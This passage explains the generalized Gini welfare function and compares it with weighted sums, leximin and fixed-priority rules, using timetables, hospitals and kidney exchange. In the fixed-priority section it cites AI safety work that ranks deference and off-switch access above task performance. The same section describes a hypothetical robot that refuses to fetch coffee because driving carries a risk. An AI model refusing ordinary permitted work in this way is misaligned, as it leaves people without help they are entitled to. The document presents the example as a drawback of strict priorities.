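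A further axiom leads to the ordinary Gini coefficient. As Gajdos (2002) explains in *Measuring Inequalities without Linearity in Envy*, it requires a transfer between neighbours in the ranking to have the same effect anywhere in the ranking. The gain from such a transfer is the difference between the two neighbours' rank weights, so the weights have to fall in equal steps. The Gini weights do, so moving one point between neighbours always gains 2/9. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the same transfer gains 2/7 at the bottom and 1/7 at the top.

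When totals differ, requiring the weights to fall in equal steps does not fully determine them. Ben-Porath and Gilboa's extension to this case is a linear combination of total income and the Gini index, and someone has to choose the proportions. The Gini weights and weights in the ratio 3:2:1 are two possible results.

Gajdos also gives a reason to reject equal steps. Weights with equal steps amount to adding up the welfare of individuals and of pairs, with each pair valued at the income of its poorer member. The value placed on pairs can represent a concern about envy. If three people have incomes of 0, 1 and 1, the poorest person's envy is then the sum of two separate envies. But being behind everyone might feel worse than that sum. A planner who agrees can also count groups of three, which makes the weights fall faster at the bottom. The halving weights are the case in which every possible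 group counts equally. For C, the three individuals contribute 4, 7 and 8, the three pairs 4, 4 and 7, and the whole group 4. These seven numbers add up to 38, and dividing by seven gives C's GGF.

### The failure of separability

Most criticism of the GGF concerns separability, which is missing from Weymark's list. Separability requires that components on which two options agree have no effect on which option ranks higher. Rank-separability guarantees this only while the sort order stays the same. With three or more components, the GGF violates full separability whenever its weights are unequal.

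Suppose two timetables have the same comfort score, but one scores 3 on punctuality and 10 on cheapness, and the other scores 4 and 7. To keep the numbers whole, the weights are 4, 2 and 1 rather than fractions that sum to 1.

| Comfort, the same for both | Total for (3, 10) | Total for (4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 |
| 10 | 42 | 40 |

The second timetable scores one point more on the worse of the two objectives and three points fewer on the better, so it wins only if the worse objective has more than three times the weight of the better one. When comfort is below both scores, the two objectives have weights of 2 and 1, and when comfort is above both, they have weights of 4 and 2. The ratio is 2 to 1 in both cases, so the first timetable wins. When comfort falls between them, it takes the middle weight, and the ratio rises to 4 to 1, so the second timetable wins. The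 preference switches at comfort scores of 3.5 and 8. A council therefore needs to know the comfort score to choose between these timetables, even though the score is the same for both.

A theorem from the late 1970s by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers is an obstacle to repairing this while keeping a compromise between the sum and maximin. If a ranking of vectors with three or more components is anonymous, strictly monotonic, separable and invariant to common changes of scale, and also satisfies minimal equity, then it either is leximin or puts any option with a larger plain sum ahead, as utilitarianism does. Minimal equity requires only that, for some pair of people, there is at least one case where narrowing the gap between them does no harm. Sakamoto considers the result close to an impossibility theorem, since neither rule takes both the total and its distribution into account, and recommends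 giving up separability.

Balasubramanian shows that without anonymity or minimal equity, a continuous ranking that satisfies the other conditions is a sum with fixed weights for named components. The main difference between the GGF and the weighted sum is therefore that the GGF is separable only within each sort order, while the weighted sum is separable across all of them.

One could instead keep separability and drop invariance, as sums of a concave function of the scores do. Sakamoto questions the usual reading of invariance because it treats 100 and 500 yen as if they could be a different distribution from 1 and 5 dollars, even when a dollar is worth 100 yen. A rule that specifies its unit and zero point and converts amounts accordingly can respond to absolute poverty and still be consistent across currencies. The theorem therefore rules out a separable compromise only for those who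 want the level of the scores to make no difference.

### The debate over rank-weighted utilitarianism

When the components are people's welfare levels, philosophers call the GGF rank-weighted utilitarianism. In *Relative priority*, Buchak (2022) defends it by arguing that the welfare of worse-off people counts for more in the overall good because they are worse off than others. She does not claim that inequality is bad in itself. She compares the overall good to a chain, whose strength depends on its weakest link even though strengthening one link does not weaken the others. Similarly, a person's rank affects how much their welfare contributes to the overall good, but not how well off they are.

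Derek Parfit's example of a divided world illustrates the separability objection with people. In Buchak's version, Ann and Bob do not know that Cecil exists. They could have welfare levels of 125 and 200, or of 100 and 300. With weights in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, the first option scores higher if Cecil is at 150 (1,275 to 1,250), and the second scores higher if he is at 0 (600 to 575). It seems strange that Cecil's situation should decide which option is better when nothing that happens to Ann and Bob affects him.

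Buchak replies that when one outcome is better than another, it is better for a particular group. For the group of Ann and Bob, which outcome is better doesn't depend on Cecil's welfare. For the group of three, his welfare affects how much theirs counts, and she sees nothing wrong with that because he is one of the three. She admits that the better option for a small group may be the worse one for a larger group that contains it, and compares this to the conflicts people already face between the good of their family and the good of their country. The reply is consistent, but a planner who wants to help Ann and Bob still needs to know who else belongs in the group, and the GGF doesn't specify that.

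Two further objections concern the weights. One is that unequal weights treat some people as more important than others. Buchak replies that treating people alike requires anonymity, under which swapping two people's positions changes nothing, but does not require equal weights. The other is that the function ignores how badly off people are in absolute terms. A sandwich for a starving person seems more urgent than one for a person with plenty to eat, even if there is nobody else to compare them with. She replies that the sandwich adds more to the starving person's welfare, and that the intuition fades when comparing equal gains in welfare. For those who still have it, she offers a hybrid that applies rank weights to a concave function of welfare.

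Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that the failure of separability also causes problems under uncertainty. His argument combines four distributions among four people into two policies whose results depend on a coin toss. The values in the table use the Gini weights.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | (32, 32, 32, 32), value 32 | (16, 64, 80, 80), value 47 |
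| Second policy | (16, 64, 32, 32), value 27 | (32, 32, 80, 80), value 44 |

The first policy has the better distribution whichever way the coin lands, but each person has the same prospects under both policies. For example, the first person has an even chance of 32 or 16 under each. A supporter of the GGF therefore has to give up one of two attractive principles. One is that a policy with a better result in every case is the better policy, and the other is that two policies are equally worth choosing if everyone has the same prospects under both. The same conflict affects every theory of distribution that rejects separability, including standard forms of egalitarianism.

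Nebel mainly criticizes an argument that Buchak published in 2017. She imagined someone choosing for society behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being any of its members, and argued that this person should be cautious and give more weight to the worse positions. Nebel points out that such a person would know neither who they are nor how the coin will land. They would face the same eight equally likely welfare levels under both policies and would therefore be indifferent, although the first policy is better by Buchak's own rule whether the coin lands heads or tails. He concludes that the veil is a poor argument for rank weights, but does not claim to have refuted the rule. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, also rejects the argument and considers the assumption of equal chances untenable. These criticisms do not affect Weymark's theorem, which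 does not depend on the veil.

### When the components are criteria

D'Aspremont and Gevers note that social evaluation is a kind of multi-objective decision, in which each person's assessment of an option is one objective. The theorem therefore covers criteria as well as people, but some of its axioms are harder to justify for criteria.

Anonymity loses the most. A council that knows its passengers care more about punctuality than comfort has every reason to treat the two differently.

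D'Aspremont and Gevers report a theorem that does not require anonymity or separability. It keeps continuity, monotonicity and invariance, and adds the condition that a mixture of two vectors is at least as good as the worse of them. The rules that satisfy these conditions score a vector by the smallest of a set of weighted sums. For a GGF, that set includes the sum for every assignment of the rank weights to the objectives, and a council can remove the assignments it knows are wrong. Suppose it keeps only the three of the six that give punctuality more weight than comfort. Timetable A, with scores (1, 10, 10), still gets 34/7. Its mirror image (10, 10, 1), which is punctual but uncomfortable, rises from 34/7 to 52/7.

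Applied to criteria, the transfer principle expresses only a preference for balanced scores. That preference may suit a bus service, but it is less reasonable for an employer who wants a specialist and may well prefer scores of (1, 9) to (5, 5).

Monotonicity, however, becomes easier to accept. Balasubramanian's doubt about enriching one person does not carry over to objectives, since comfort cannot object to an improvement in cheapness.

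The failure of separability has a different practical consequence for criteria, because the council chooses them. If it scores only punctuality and cheapness, with weights in the ratio 2 : 1, then (3, 10) beats (4, 7) by 16 to 15. If someone adds accessibility, on which both timetables score 5, and the weights become 4 : 2 : 1, then (4, 7) wins by 33 to 32. A member who prefers the second timetable could thus change the decision by proposing a criterion on which both score the same. This would not work if each criterion had its own fixed weight, as long as punctuality and cheapness kept their relative weights.

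## Comparison with weighted sums and lexicographic rules

A weighted sum with fixed weights can also rank a compromise first. If punctuality has a weight of 0.6 and cheapness and comfort have 0.2 each, C ranks first among the three timetables, as it does under the GGF. C stays first for any punctuality weight between 5/11 and 5/7 if the other two objectives share the rest equally.

### Weights on objectives and weights on ranks

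These weights work only because whoever chose them knew that punctuality was the weak objective. Suppose the council later compares three timetables with the same scores in reverse order, making comfort the weak objective. The table uses the same fixed weights, and rank weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for the GGF.

| Option | Scores | Weighted sum | GGF | Scores reversed | Weighted sum | GGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
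| A | (1, 10, 10) | 4.6 | 4.86 | (10, 10, 1) | 8.2 | 4.86 |
| B | (5, 5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.00 | (5, 5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.00 |
| C | (4, 7, 8) | 5.4 | 5.43 | (8, 7, 4) | 7.0 | 5.43 |

The weighted sum now picks the lopsided timetable, which moves from last place to first. The GGF values stay the same.

Weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 would pick the compromise in both halves of the table, but not when cheapness is the weak objective. No fixed weights can pick the compromise in every case. Let p, c and m be the weights on punctuality, cheapness and comfort. C beats A only if 3p > 3c + 2m. If punctuality and cheapness swap scores, the two options become (7, 4, 8) and (10, 1, 10), and the compromise wins only if 3c > 3p + 2m. Adding the two conditions gives 0 > 4m, which is impossible unless m is negative. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* rejects the weighted sum for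 this lack of control over how balanced the result is.

If the council really does value punctuality three times as much as comfort, the weighted sum is still suitable and the GGF is the wrong rule, because it is anonymous and treats the two objectives alike. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, calls the weighted sum fully compensatory, meaning that a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for any loss on another. A bus company wants this when the components are its spending on fuel, wages and repairs, because only the total matters to its accounts and it gains nothing by keeping the three bills equal.

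### Options that no weighted sum picks

Even a council that chooses its weights after seeing the options may be unable to select a balanced one with a weighted sum. Suppose three options have scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With weights of w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two sums is always at least 5, so (4, 4) never ranks first, even though neither of the other options dominates it. The GGF with a weight of 2/3 on the worse score and 1/3 on the better one gives 10/3 to each extreme option and 4 to the balanced option. The balanced option ranks first whenever the weight on the worse score is above 0.6.

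The reason is visible on a graph, where points that tie under a weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum means sliding that line outward until it touches the last available option. The segment between (10, 0) and (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), so (4, 4) lies behind it, and the sliding line always passes (4, 4) before it passes one of the extremes. A coin toss between the extremes would yield (5, 5) on average, but no single toss does. Under the GGF, the line of ties bends where the two scores are equal, and its corner can touch (4, 4) last. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls Pareto-optimal options that no weighted sum picks "unsupported", which is the standard term. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) cites work on this limitation of weighted sums from 1985 and 1997.

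Frommann demonstrated the effect on a curve of 10,001 possible designs, each with two costs between 0 and 1. The curve bulged away from the ideal point at (0, 0), so intermediate designs were worse than points on a straight line between the two ends. Frommann tried 99 pairs of weights, from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 0.01, and the weighted sum selected only the ends of the curve, where one cost is 0 and the other is 1. The cost version of the GGF would instead select the design with equal costs, about 0.56 each, whenever the weight on the larger cost exceeded 0.56. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, warns that weighted sums tend to produce extreme solutions, which is a problem when nobody knows the shape of the trade-off in advance.

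According to a standard theorem for costs, stated in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), every Pareto-optimal option minimizes some weighted sum if the attainable cost vectors, together with all worse vectors, form a convex set. The same holds for benefits, with maximizing in place of minimizing. Many budgeting problems meet this condition because money can be divided as finely as the planner likes.

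Even then, the right weights may not single out the desired solution. Suppose two villages share a fund of 10, and a unit of benefit costs 1 in the first village and 1.5 in the second. Spending the whole fund gives benefits ranging from (10, 0) through (4, 4) to (0, 6.67). If the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1.5, all these divisions have the same weighted sum, so (4, 4) is tied with the rest. Any other ratio gives the whole fund to one village. The GGF with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 has its only maximum at (4, 4), where its value is 4, compared with 3.33 at (10, 0) and 2.22 at (0, 6.67).

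Like a plain weighted sum, the GGF can never select some undominated options. If (2, 6) is added to the original three options, none of them dominates it, but no GGF picks it. When the weight on the worse score is at most 0.6, the extremes have a higher GGF value than (2, 6). Above 0.6, (4, 4) has a value of 4, while (2, 6) has less than 3.6. The GGF is a weighted sum of sorted scores, so it misses options that are unsupported after sorting. On Frommann's bulging curve, it can select only the two ends and the equal-cost design.

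Someone who wants (2, 6) has to use a rule that depends on which objective has which value. One way is to multiply each objective by its own factor and then apply maximin. With factors of 3 and 1, (2, 6) scores 6, (4, 4) scores 4 and the extremes score 0. Frommann tested a similar rule for costs, and it found designs in the interior of the curve.

### Leximin

A lexicographic rule compares two options by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are tied, and so on, just as a dictionary orders words. Leximin applies this method to scores sorted from worst to best, so it compares the worst scores first, whichever objectives they belong to. The fixed-priority rule applies it to named objectives in an order of importance set in advance.

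Leximin ranks B first, C second and A third in both halves of the table. A fixed-priority rule with punctuality at the top gives the same ranking for the original scores, but puts the lopsided timetable first when the scores are reversed.

Leximin breaks maximin's tie between (5, 5, 5) and (5, 10, 10) in favour of the second option. It is also separable, meaning that objectives on which two options agree never affect how it ranks them. Maximin and the GGF lack this property. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives an example in which maximin ranks (1, 7, 8) level with (1, 3, 5), but ranks the first option higher once 10 is added to the first score of both. Leximin ranks the first option higher before and after the change.

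Leximin also uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them. If the council squares every score, leximin still ranks the timetables B, C, A. The GGF values, however, become 43.4 for A, 25 for B and 32.3 for C, which moves A from last place to first in the GGF ranking. Leximin is therefore the safer choice when scores are only grades on a common scale, such as "poor", "fair" and "good".

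Leximin gives priority to the worst off no matter how much the others lose. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe this priority as absolute, because a worse-off person's gain comes first however tiny it is and however much other people could have gained instead. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, give the example of a patient whose welfare is very expensive to improve. Suppose, for instance, that ten patients share a budget of 100. A unit of money buys one unit of benefit for nine of them but only 0.01 for the tenth, who has an incurable disease. Maximin and leximin both give everyone a benefit of 0.92, which takes 92% of the budget for the tenth patient alone. If the other nine shared the whole budget, they could have 11.1 each.

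A cap on spending per patient helps leximin but not maximin. If the hospital spends at most 10 on the tenth patient, that patient's benefit is at most 0.1. A plan that gives everyone 0.1 and leaves 89.1 of the budget unspent then satisfies maximin. Under leximin, the hospital spends the remaining money to raise the other nine patients to a benefit of 10 each.

Leximin is more attractive when helping the worst off takes little from everyone else. In kidney exchange, for example, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor can swap donors. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, study how to choose at random among the possible sets of swaps, where each patient's score is the probability of being included. If only two-way swaps are possible and the programme always carries out as many as it can, the leximin solution has cumulated sums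 at least as high as those of any alternative, so it also maximizes every GGF.

Three-way swaps can create a conflict between maximising the total and protecting the least fortunate patient. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the second of four patients can either swap with the first or join a three-way swap with the third and fourth. If the three-way swap has probability x, the four patients' chances are 1 − x, 1, x and x. The plain sum is highest at x = 1, which gives the first patient no chance. Leximin gives x = 1/2. The GGF also gives 1/2 if the largest rank weight exceeds the sum of the next two, as it does with weights in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. With the Gini weights, 7 : 5 : 3 : 1, it gives x = 1, like the plain sum. Chang and colleagues prove that a programme can include any patient who belongs to some two-way or three-way swap by giving up at most three places in total,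 so protecting the least fortunate patients reduces the total only slightly.

### The fixed-priority rule

The fixed-priority rule is for a requirement that comes before everything else, such as safety. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive a version of it from some standard axioms of rational choice and an axiom they call Safety First. Under Safety First, any chance of a critically unsafe outcome makes an action worse than every safe action. The resulting rule compares actions by their probability of safety and considers other rewards only if those probabilities are equal.

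No GGF can express a lexicographic rule that puts a particular objective first. If the objectives are safety and speed, (9, 2) and (2, 9) tie under every GGF. A weighted sum can give safety more weight, but if speed has no upper limit, a large enough gain in speed can always make up for a loss of safety.

Shakerinava and colleagues compare the fixed-priority rule with two common substitutes, using the example of a traveller who can take a short cut through a dangerous area. One adds a penalty for danger to the length of the route, and in their illustration the traveller still takes the short cut. The other sets a limit on danger and minimizes length within it. If the limit is zero, the traveller goes around the area, as under the fixed-priority rule, but with any higher limit the traveller may go through it. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a system following the fixed-priority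 rule never needs to randomize its actions and has a single plan that is best from every starting point. Neither property is guaranteed when a system maximizes one objective subject to limits on others.

Designers of AI systems use lexicographic rules to put safety ahead of other objectives. *LPPG-RL* (2025) trains systems by trial and error on objectives in a strict order of priority, typically with safety first. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference to humans, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness and low impact above task performance.

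A strict priority can favor the top objective too heavily, however. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a robot whose highest rule is not to kill might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. The same problem arises whenever the top objective is measured on a fine scale, because exact ties are then rare and the lower objectives hardly ever matter. For example, (7.001, 0) beats (7, 10). Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the lexicographic rule suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

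A minimum standard is enough for many decisions. A council can reject every timetable that breaks the legal limits on drivers' hours and apply the GGF to the rest. Safety then has priority up to the standard, but a slightly larger margin of safety doesn't override the other objectives.

### Leximin as the limit of steep weights

For whole-number scores from 0 to M, the GGF gives the same ranking as leximin if each rank weight is M + 1 times the next. With scores from 0 to 10 and three objectives, the weights are 121, 11 and 1. The GGF value is then a base-11 number whose digits are the sorted scores, starting with the worst. Comparing two such numbers means comparing their first digits, then the next digits if those tie, as leximin does with the sorted scores. The GGF value is 665 for B, 569 for C and 241 for A.

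A ratio of M is also sufficient, because sorting rules out the most difficult cases. If an option's worst score is at least 1, none of its other scores can be 0. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the closest comparison is between (1, 1, 1) and (0, 10, 10), and leximin's choice, (1, 1, 1), still has the higher total, 111 to 110. For scores that are only 0 or 1, the required ratio is 1, so leximin and the plain sum agree on pass-or-fail criteria, where both count the passes.

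The fixed-priority rule is the corresponding limit of the weighted sum, in which each named objective has a much larger weight than the next. Nayebi combines the five objectives this way, with strict gaps between the weights. A ratio of M between consecutive weights is too small here because the weighted sum does not sort the scores. For example, when M = 10 and the weights are 100, 10 and 1, (1, 0, 0) totals 100 and ranks below (0, 10, 10), which totals 110. With weights of 121, 11 and 1, the totals are 121 and 120, so (1, 0, 0) ranks higher.

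Steep weights quickly become unwieldy. Ten objectives with whole-number scores from 0 to 100 and a ratio of 101 between successive weights need a largest weight of about 10¹⁸. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot accurately combine a weight that large with a smallest weight of 1. For this reason, Chen and Hooker consider a published single-step method for leximin impractical for most purposes. The usual alternative is to solve a series of problems, first maximizing the worst score, then holding it at that level while maximizing the next worst, and so on.

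No fixed weights reproduce leximin on a continuous scale. Leximin ranks (ε, ε) above (0, 10) for every positive ε. If the second rank weight is positive, the GGF reverses this ranking once ε is small enough. If the second weight is zero, the GGF is maximin and leaves (4, 6) and (4, 10) tied.

Endriss cites a result by the economist Hervé Moulin that no numerical function, including the GGF, represents leximin. Suppose one did. For each number t between 0 and 5, it would have to give (t, 10) a higher value than (t, 6), which leaves a gap between the two values. A larger t makes both options better than either option with a smaller t, so gaps for different values of t cannot overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 5 than there are fractions.

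The generalized Gini ranking therefore matches leximin on any finite list of options if the weights are steep enough, but for any given weights there are other options that the two rank differently. The leximin limit depends on the ratios between weights, although *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* describes it as the differences tending to infinity. Multiplying weights of 3, 2 and 1 by a million makes the differences enormous without changing any ranking.

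### How far the GGF prevents domination

With moderate weights, the GGF allows a large enough gain on a strong score to offset a loss on a weak one. With weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, a gain of more than four points on the best score outweighs a loss of one point on the worst. For example, moving from (4, 5, 5) to (3, 5, 10) raises the total from 31 to 32. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is the maximum trade-off rate between any two scores. This rate is always 1 for the plain sum and has no upper limit for leximin.

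Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, expresses these rates as "leaky" transfers, in which the worse-off person receives less than the better-off person gives up. With weights of 4 : 2 : 1, a transfer from the best-off to the worst-off is an improvement if less than 75% leaks away and their order does not change. Between people next to each other in the ranking, the leak must be less than 50%. Under leximin, such a transfer is an improvement however much leaks away, as long as the worse-off person receives something.

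On a bounded scale, one can calculate the worst imbalance that a given set of weights allows. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the weights sum to 1, the best possible option with a zero on one objective has a GGF of 10(1 − w₁). With w₁ = 4/7 this is about 4.29, so (0, 10, 10) beats (4, 4, 4). If a council never wants a timetable with a zero to beat one that scores at least 4 on every objective, it needs a first weight of at least 0.6. To protect timetables that score at least 1 on every objective, it needs at least 0.9. On an open-ended scale, such as income, maximin is the only GGF that offers this protection.

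The GGF can also switch abruptly between neglect and equality. In the hospital with ten patients, each unit of money spent on the tenth patient changes the GGF by the same amount until that patient catches up with the others. The GGF is therefore highest either when the hospital spends nothing on the tenth patient or when it makes everyone equal. Equality gives the higher value only if w₁ is above 100/109, or about 0.92. With Gini weights, w₁ is 0.19, so the tenth patient gets nothing. A hospital that wants to give the patient some help, but not most of the budget, has to set a minimum separately or use a rule whose trade-off rates change gradually.

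The GGF is therefore best suited to cases where the scores share a meaningful scale, no objective has priority over the others, and a large enough gain on one objective can make up for a weak score on another. The bus timetables fit this description if the council has no view on which objective matters most.

When the components are people, the trade-off also depends on how many there are. With Gini weights and 100 people, the worst-off person has a weight of about 0.02 and the other 99 together have the remaining 0.98. A gain of slightly more than 0.02 points for each of the others therefore outweighs a loss of one point for the worst-off person. In a population of a million, a gain of about 0.000002 points each is enough.

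*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that maximin follows from two conditions. The first is that tiny gains for well-off people, however many, cannot justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. The second is that copying the whole population should not change which outcome is better. Maximin favors a tiny gain for the worst off even when it imposes large losses on any number of well-off people. The Gini weights satisfy the second condition but not the first, so tiny gains for enough well-off people can outweigh a much larger loss for the worst off.

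Because the halving weights fail the copying test, they can block the tiny gains without becoming maximin. The worst-off person always has more than half the total weight, so making up for a one-point loss to that person requires gains of more than one point for each of the others, however many there are. The other half of the dilemma remains, because a one-point gain for the worst-off person outweighs a loss of 1,000 points for everyone above the eleventh-worst, whether that is ten people or ten million, as long as the losses leave the order unchanged.

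## Common scales and the choice of weights

Sorting scores on different objectives makes sense only if the scores share a scale. The council created one by grading everything from 0 to 10. Raw data usually come in different units, however, and the choice of units can change which option ranks highest.

### When the units change

Suppose the rank weights are 2/3 for the worse score and 1/3 for the better one, and two options have scores of (8, 0.5) and (4, 0.9), where the second objective is a share between 0 and 1. The first option wins, with a GGF of 3 against 1.93. If the shares are written as percentages, the scores become (8, 50) and (4, 90), and the second option wins by 32.7 to 22. The options are the same, but the share is now the better score in both, so its weight has fallen from 2/3 to 1/3.

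Dividing the second objective's weight by 100 adapts a weighted sum to the new unit. The GGF can't be corrected this way, because its weights apply to ranks rather than objectives. Its ranking of the alternatives is guaranteed to stay the same only when all the scores are rescaled or shifted alike. Shifting one objective's scores can change the ranking just as rescaling them can. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, adding 10 points to every punctuality score moves timetable A from last place to first.

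Baak, Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion*, state that the values must be commensurate before they are sorted. Some applications meet this requirement easily, such as a traffic-light task in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, where the components are waiting times on four roads, all in the same unit. But a shared unit is not always enough. Another task in the same paper balances sea otters against the abalone they eat. Both densities are numbers per square metre, but otters naturally live much further apart, so equal densities would not be a sensible balance. The paper uses scaled densities instead.

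Other applications depend on an easily overlooked conversion to a common scale. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* tests its methods on a game that values gold and gems at 1 and stones at 0.4. If the score vector uses these values, a perfectly balanced haul contains five stones for every two pieces of gold. The battery task in *Multi-objective Bandits* combines charge, temperature and ageing, and the method assumes that every cost lies between 0 and 1. Someone therefore has to decide which temperature counts as 1, and that choice helps determine how much ageing is as bad as a given amount of heat.

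### Building a common scale

The most common fix is range normalization, which gives the worst available value on each objective a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. This removes the units, but it assumes that going from the worst value to the best matters equally on every objective, even if the timetables differ by two minutes on one and two hours on another. It also makes the ranking depend on which options are available. The table applies range normalization to new timetables, with rank weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

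| Timetable | Buses per hour | On time | GGF without G | GGF with G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 70% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| E | 7 | 80% | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| F | 2 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| G | 2 | 50% | – | 0 |

Without G, punctuality ranges from 70% to 100%, so D has normalized scores of (1, 0) and E has (0.5, 0.33). Adding G extends the range down to 50%, which raises D to (1, 0.4) and E to (0.5, 0.6). The winner changes from E to D, even though the other three timetables all dominate G, so nobody would choose it. A weighted sum of normalized scores has the same weakness. Fixing the ranges before anyone knows the options avoids the problem, but someone then has to justify the end points.

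In their simulations, Baak and colleagues normalize costs over the items on offer. Normalizing makes little difference there, because each objective has 40 random costs between 1 and 100, so the ranges are already nearly equal. Real data may be less regular. If one item cost 1,000 and the others at most 100, the others would all fall in the bottom tenth of the scale for that objective.

Another fix is to measure how far each option falls short of the best attainable value on each objective. Ordered weighted regret, which Ogryczak, Perny and Weng proposed in 2011 and *Multi-objective Bandits* mentions, applies the cost version of the GGF to these shortfalls. Subtracting from the best value corrects for different zero points but not for different units. For D, E and F, the shortfalls in buses and percentage points are (0, 30), (5, 20) and (10, 0), and F has the lowest cost. If punctuality is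 measured as a fraction instead, the shortfalls are (0, 0.3), (5, 0.2) and (10, 0), and D has the lowest cost.

Dividing by the best attainable value removes the units, provided that zero is meaningful on every objective. It can also change how the GGF divides resources. In the hospital example, a budget of 100 could give any one of nine patients a benefit of 100, or the tenth a benefit of 1. When each benefit is divided by its maximum, a unit of money is worth the same to every patient, so any GGF with strictly decreasing weights splits the budget equally. The tenth patient gets a benefit of 0.1 and the others get 10 each. This stops the tenth patient from absorbing nearly the whole budget, but only by treating a benefit of 0.1 for that patient as equal to 10 for anyone else.

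A third approach compares each score with a baseline, such as the present situation. Suppose two villages have benefits of 2 and 8, and the council can distribute 4 more units. If the council maximizes a GGF with strictly decreasing weights over the benefit levels, it gives all 4 units to the first village, for a result of (6, 8). If it maximizes the same GGF over the gains, it gives each village 2 units, for a result of (4, 10). Measuring from the baseline therefore accepts the existing inequality. That may be reasonable if the villages paid for what they have, but much less so if the old timetable prompted the complaint.

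A council can also compare fares and lateness directly by asking which fare is as bad as 30% of buses running late. This takes more work than using a formula, but the members can see what they are agreeing to.

### Choosing the rank weights

Once the scores are comparable, the next choice is how steeply the weights fall. Machine learning papers often halve the weight at each rank. *Multi-objective Bandits* does this in its synthetic tests with 5 and 10 objectives, and *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* does it with up to 16, in a task that divides bandwidth among computers on a network. Halving is mild for two objectives, where the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, but extreme for 16. The worst-off computer then gets half the total weight, the worst-off four get 94%, and the better-off half of the network gets 0.4%. With the Gini weights, the worst-off computer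 would get 12% and the better-off half 25%. Halving can therefore imply quite different attitudes to inequality when the number of objectives differs.

The single-parameter family is easier to reuse across problems, because a given r spreads the weight similarly across populations of different sizes. The weights can also target a quantile. For example, equal weights on the worst-off fifth and none on the rest give that fifth's average score. Baak and colleagues point out the connection with conditional value at risk, a measure in finance that averages the worst outcomes beyond a chosen level. The score exactly at the quantile is not a GGF unless it is the worst score, because otherwise all the weight is on a rank above the worst.

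Mixing in the overall mean avoids zero weights, so improvements outside the worst-off group still count. For ten villages, putting half the weight on the mean of the worst two and half on the mean of all ten gives each of the worst two a weight of 0.30 and each of the others 0.05. A planner can explain these weights in one sentence, and if the rule is stated for the worst fifth, duplicating every village leaves the result unchanged. However, transfers within the worst-off pair or among the other eight also leave it unchanged.

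### Learning the weights from choices

People who cannot name their weights may still be able to choose between options. If a GGF describes someone's preferences and they prefer (0, 9) to (3, 3), they must give the better score at least half as much weight as the worse one. Asking them next to choose between (0, 7) and (3, 3) tests whether they give it at least three quarters as much. Each answer rules out every set of weights on one side of a boundary, because the GGFs of two fixed options are linear in the weights.

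Bourdache and Perny (2019), in *Active Preference Learning Based on Generalized Gini Functions*, extend this kind of questioning to any number of ranks. They study how to choose a set of items under a weight limit when each item's value differs from person to person. They prove that 50 questions are enough for ten people if the planner accepts an error of up to 5% of the range of possible GGF values. In their simulations, about 17 were enough on average.

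Their other strategy asks the planner to compare the current best candidate with the option that could beat it by the most under the weights still possible, without trying to pin down the weights. With ten people and 50 items, about five such questions cut the largest possible loss to a tenth of its initial value. Narrowing the weights systematically took about 17 questions to do the same, and 30 random questions were not enough. With this strategy, finding an option certain to be optimal took 2.7 questions on average for three people and 20 items, and 23.1 for ten people and 100 items.

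These results come from a simulated planner who always answers according to a hidden GGF. With a real person, one careless answer could permanently rule out the right weights. *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression* (2019) starts from a probability distribution over weights and revises it after each answer, so a mistake need not rule them out. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique and colleagues, 2026) also uses simulated people's comparisons, but to learn the scores themselves.

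Baak and colleagues infer the weights from past decisions instead of asking questions. For each decision, their method finds the set of weights that could explain it, and it then picks the weights closest to all of these sets. In simulations with 16 past decisions, it performed roughly as well as a method that asked for five comparisons per decision, or 80 in total. It did worst when the true weights were close to maximin. In more than half of the most extreme cases, it returned pure maximin, largely because the solver software defaults to that answer when maximin fits the data. A council should therefore be careful about concluding from a pure maximin estimate that it cares only about the worst score.

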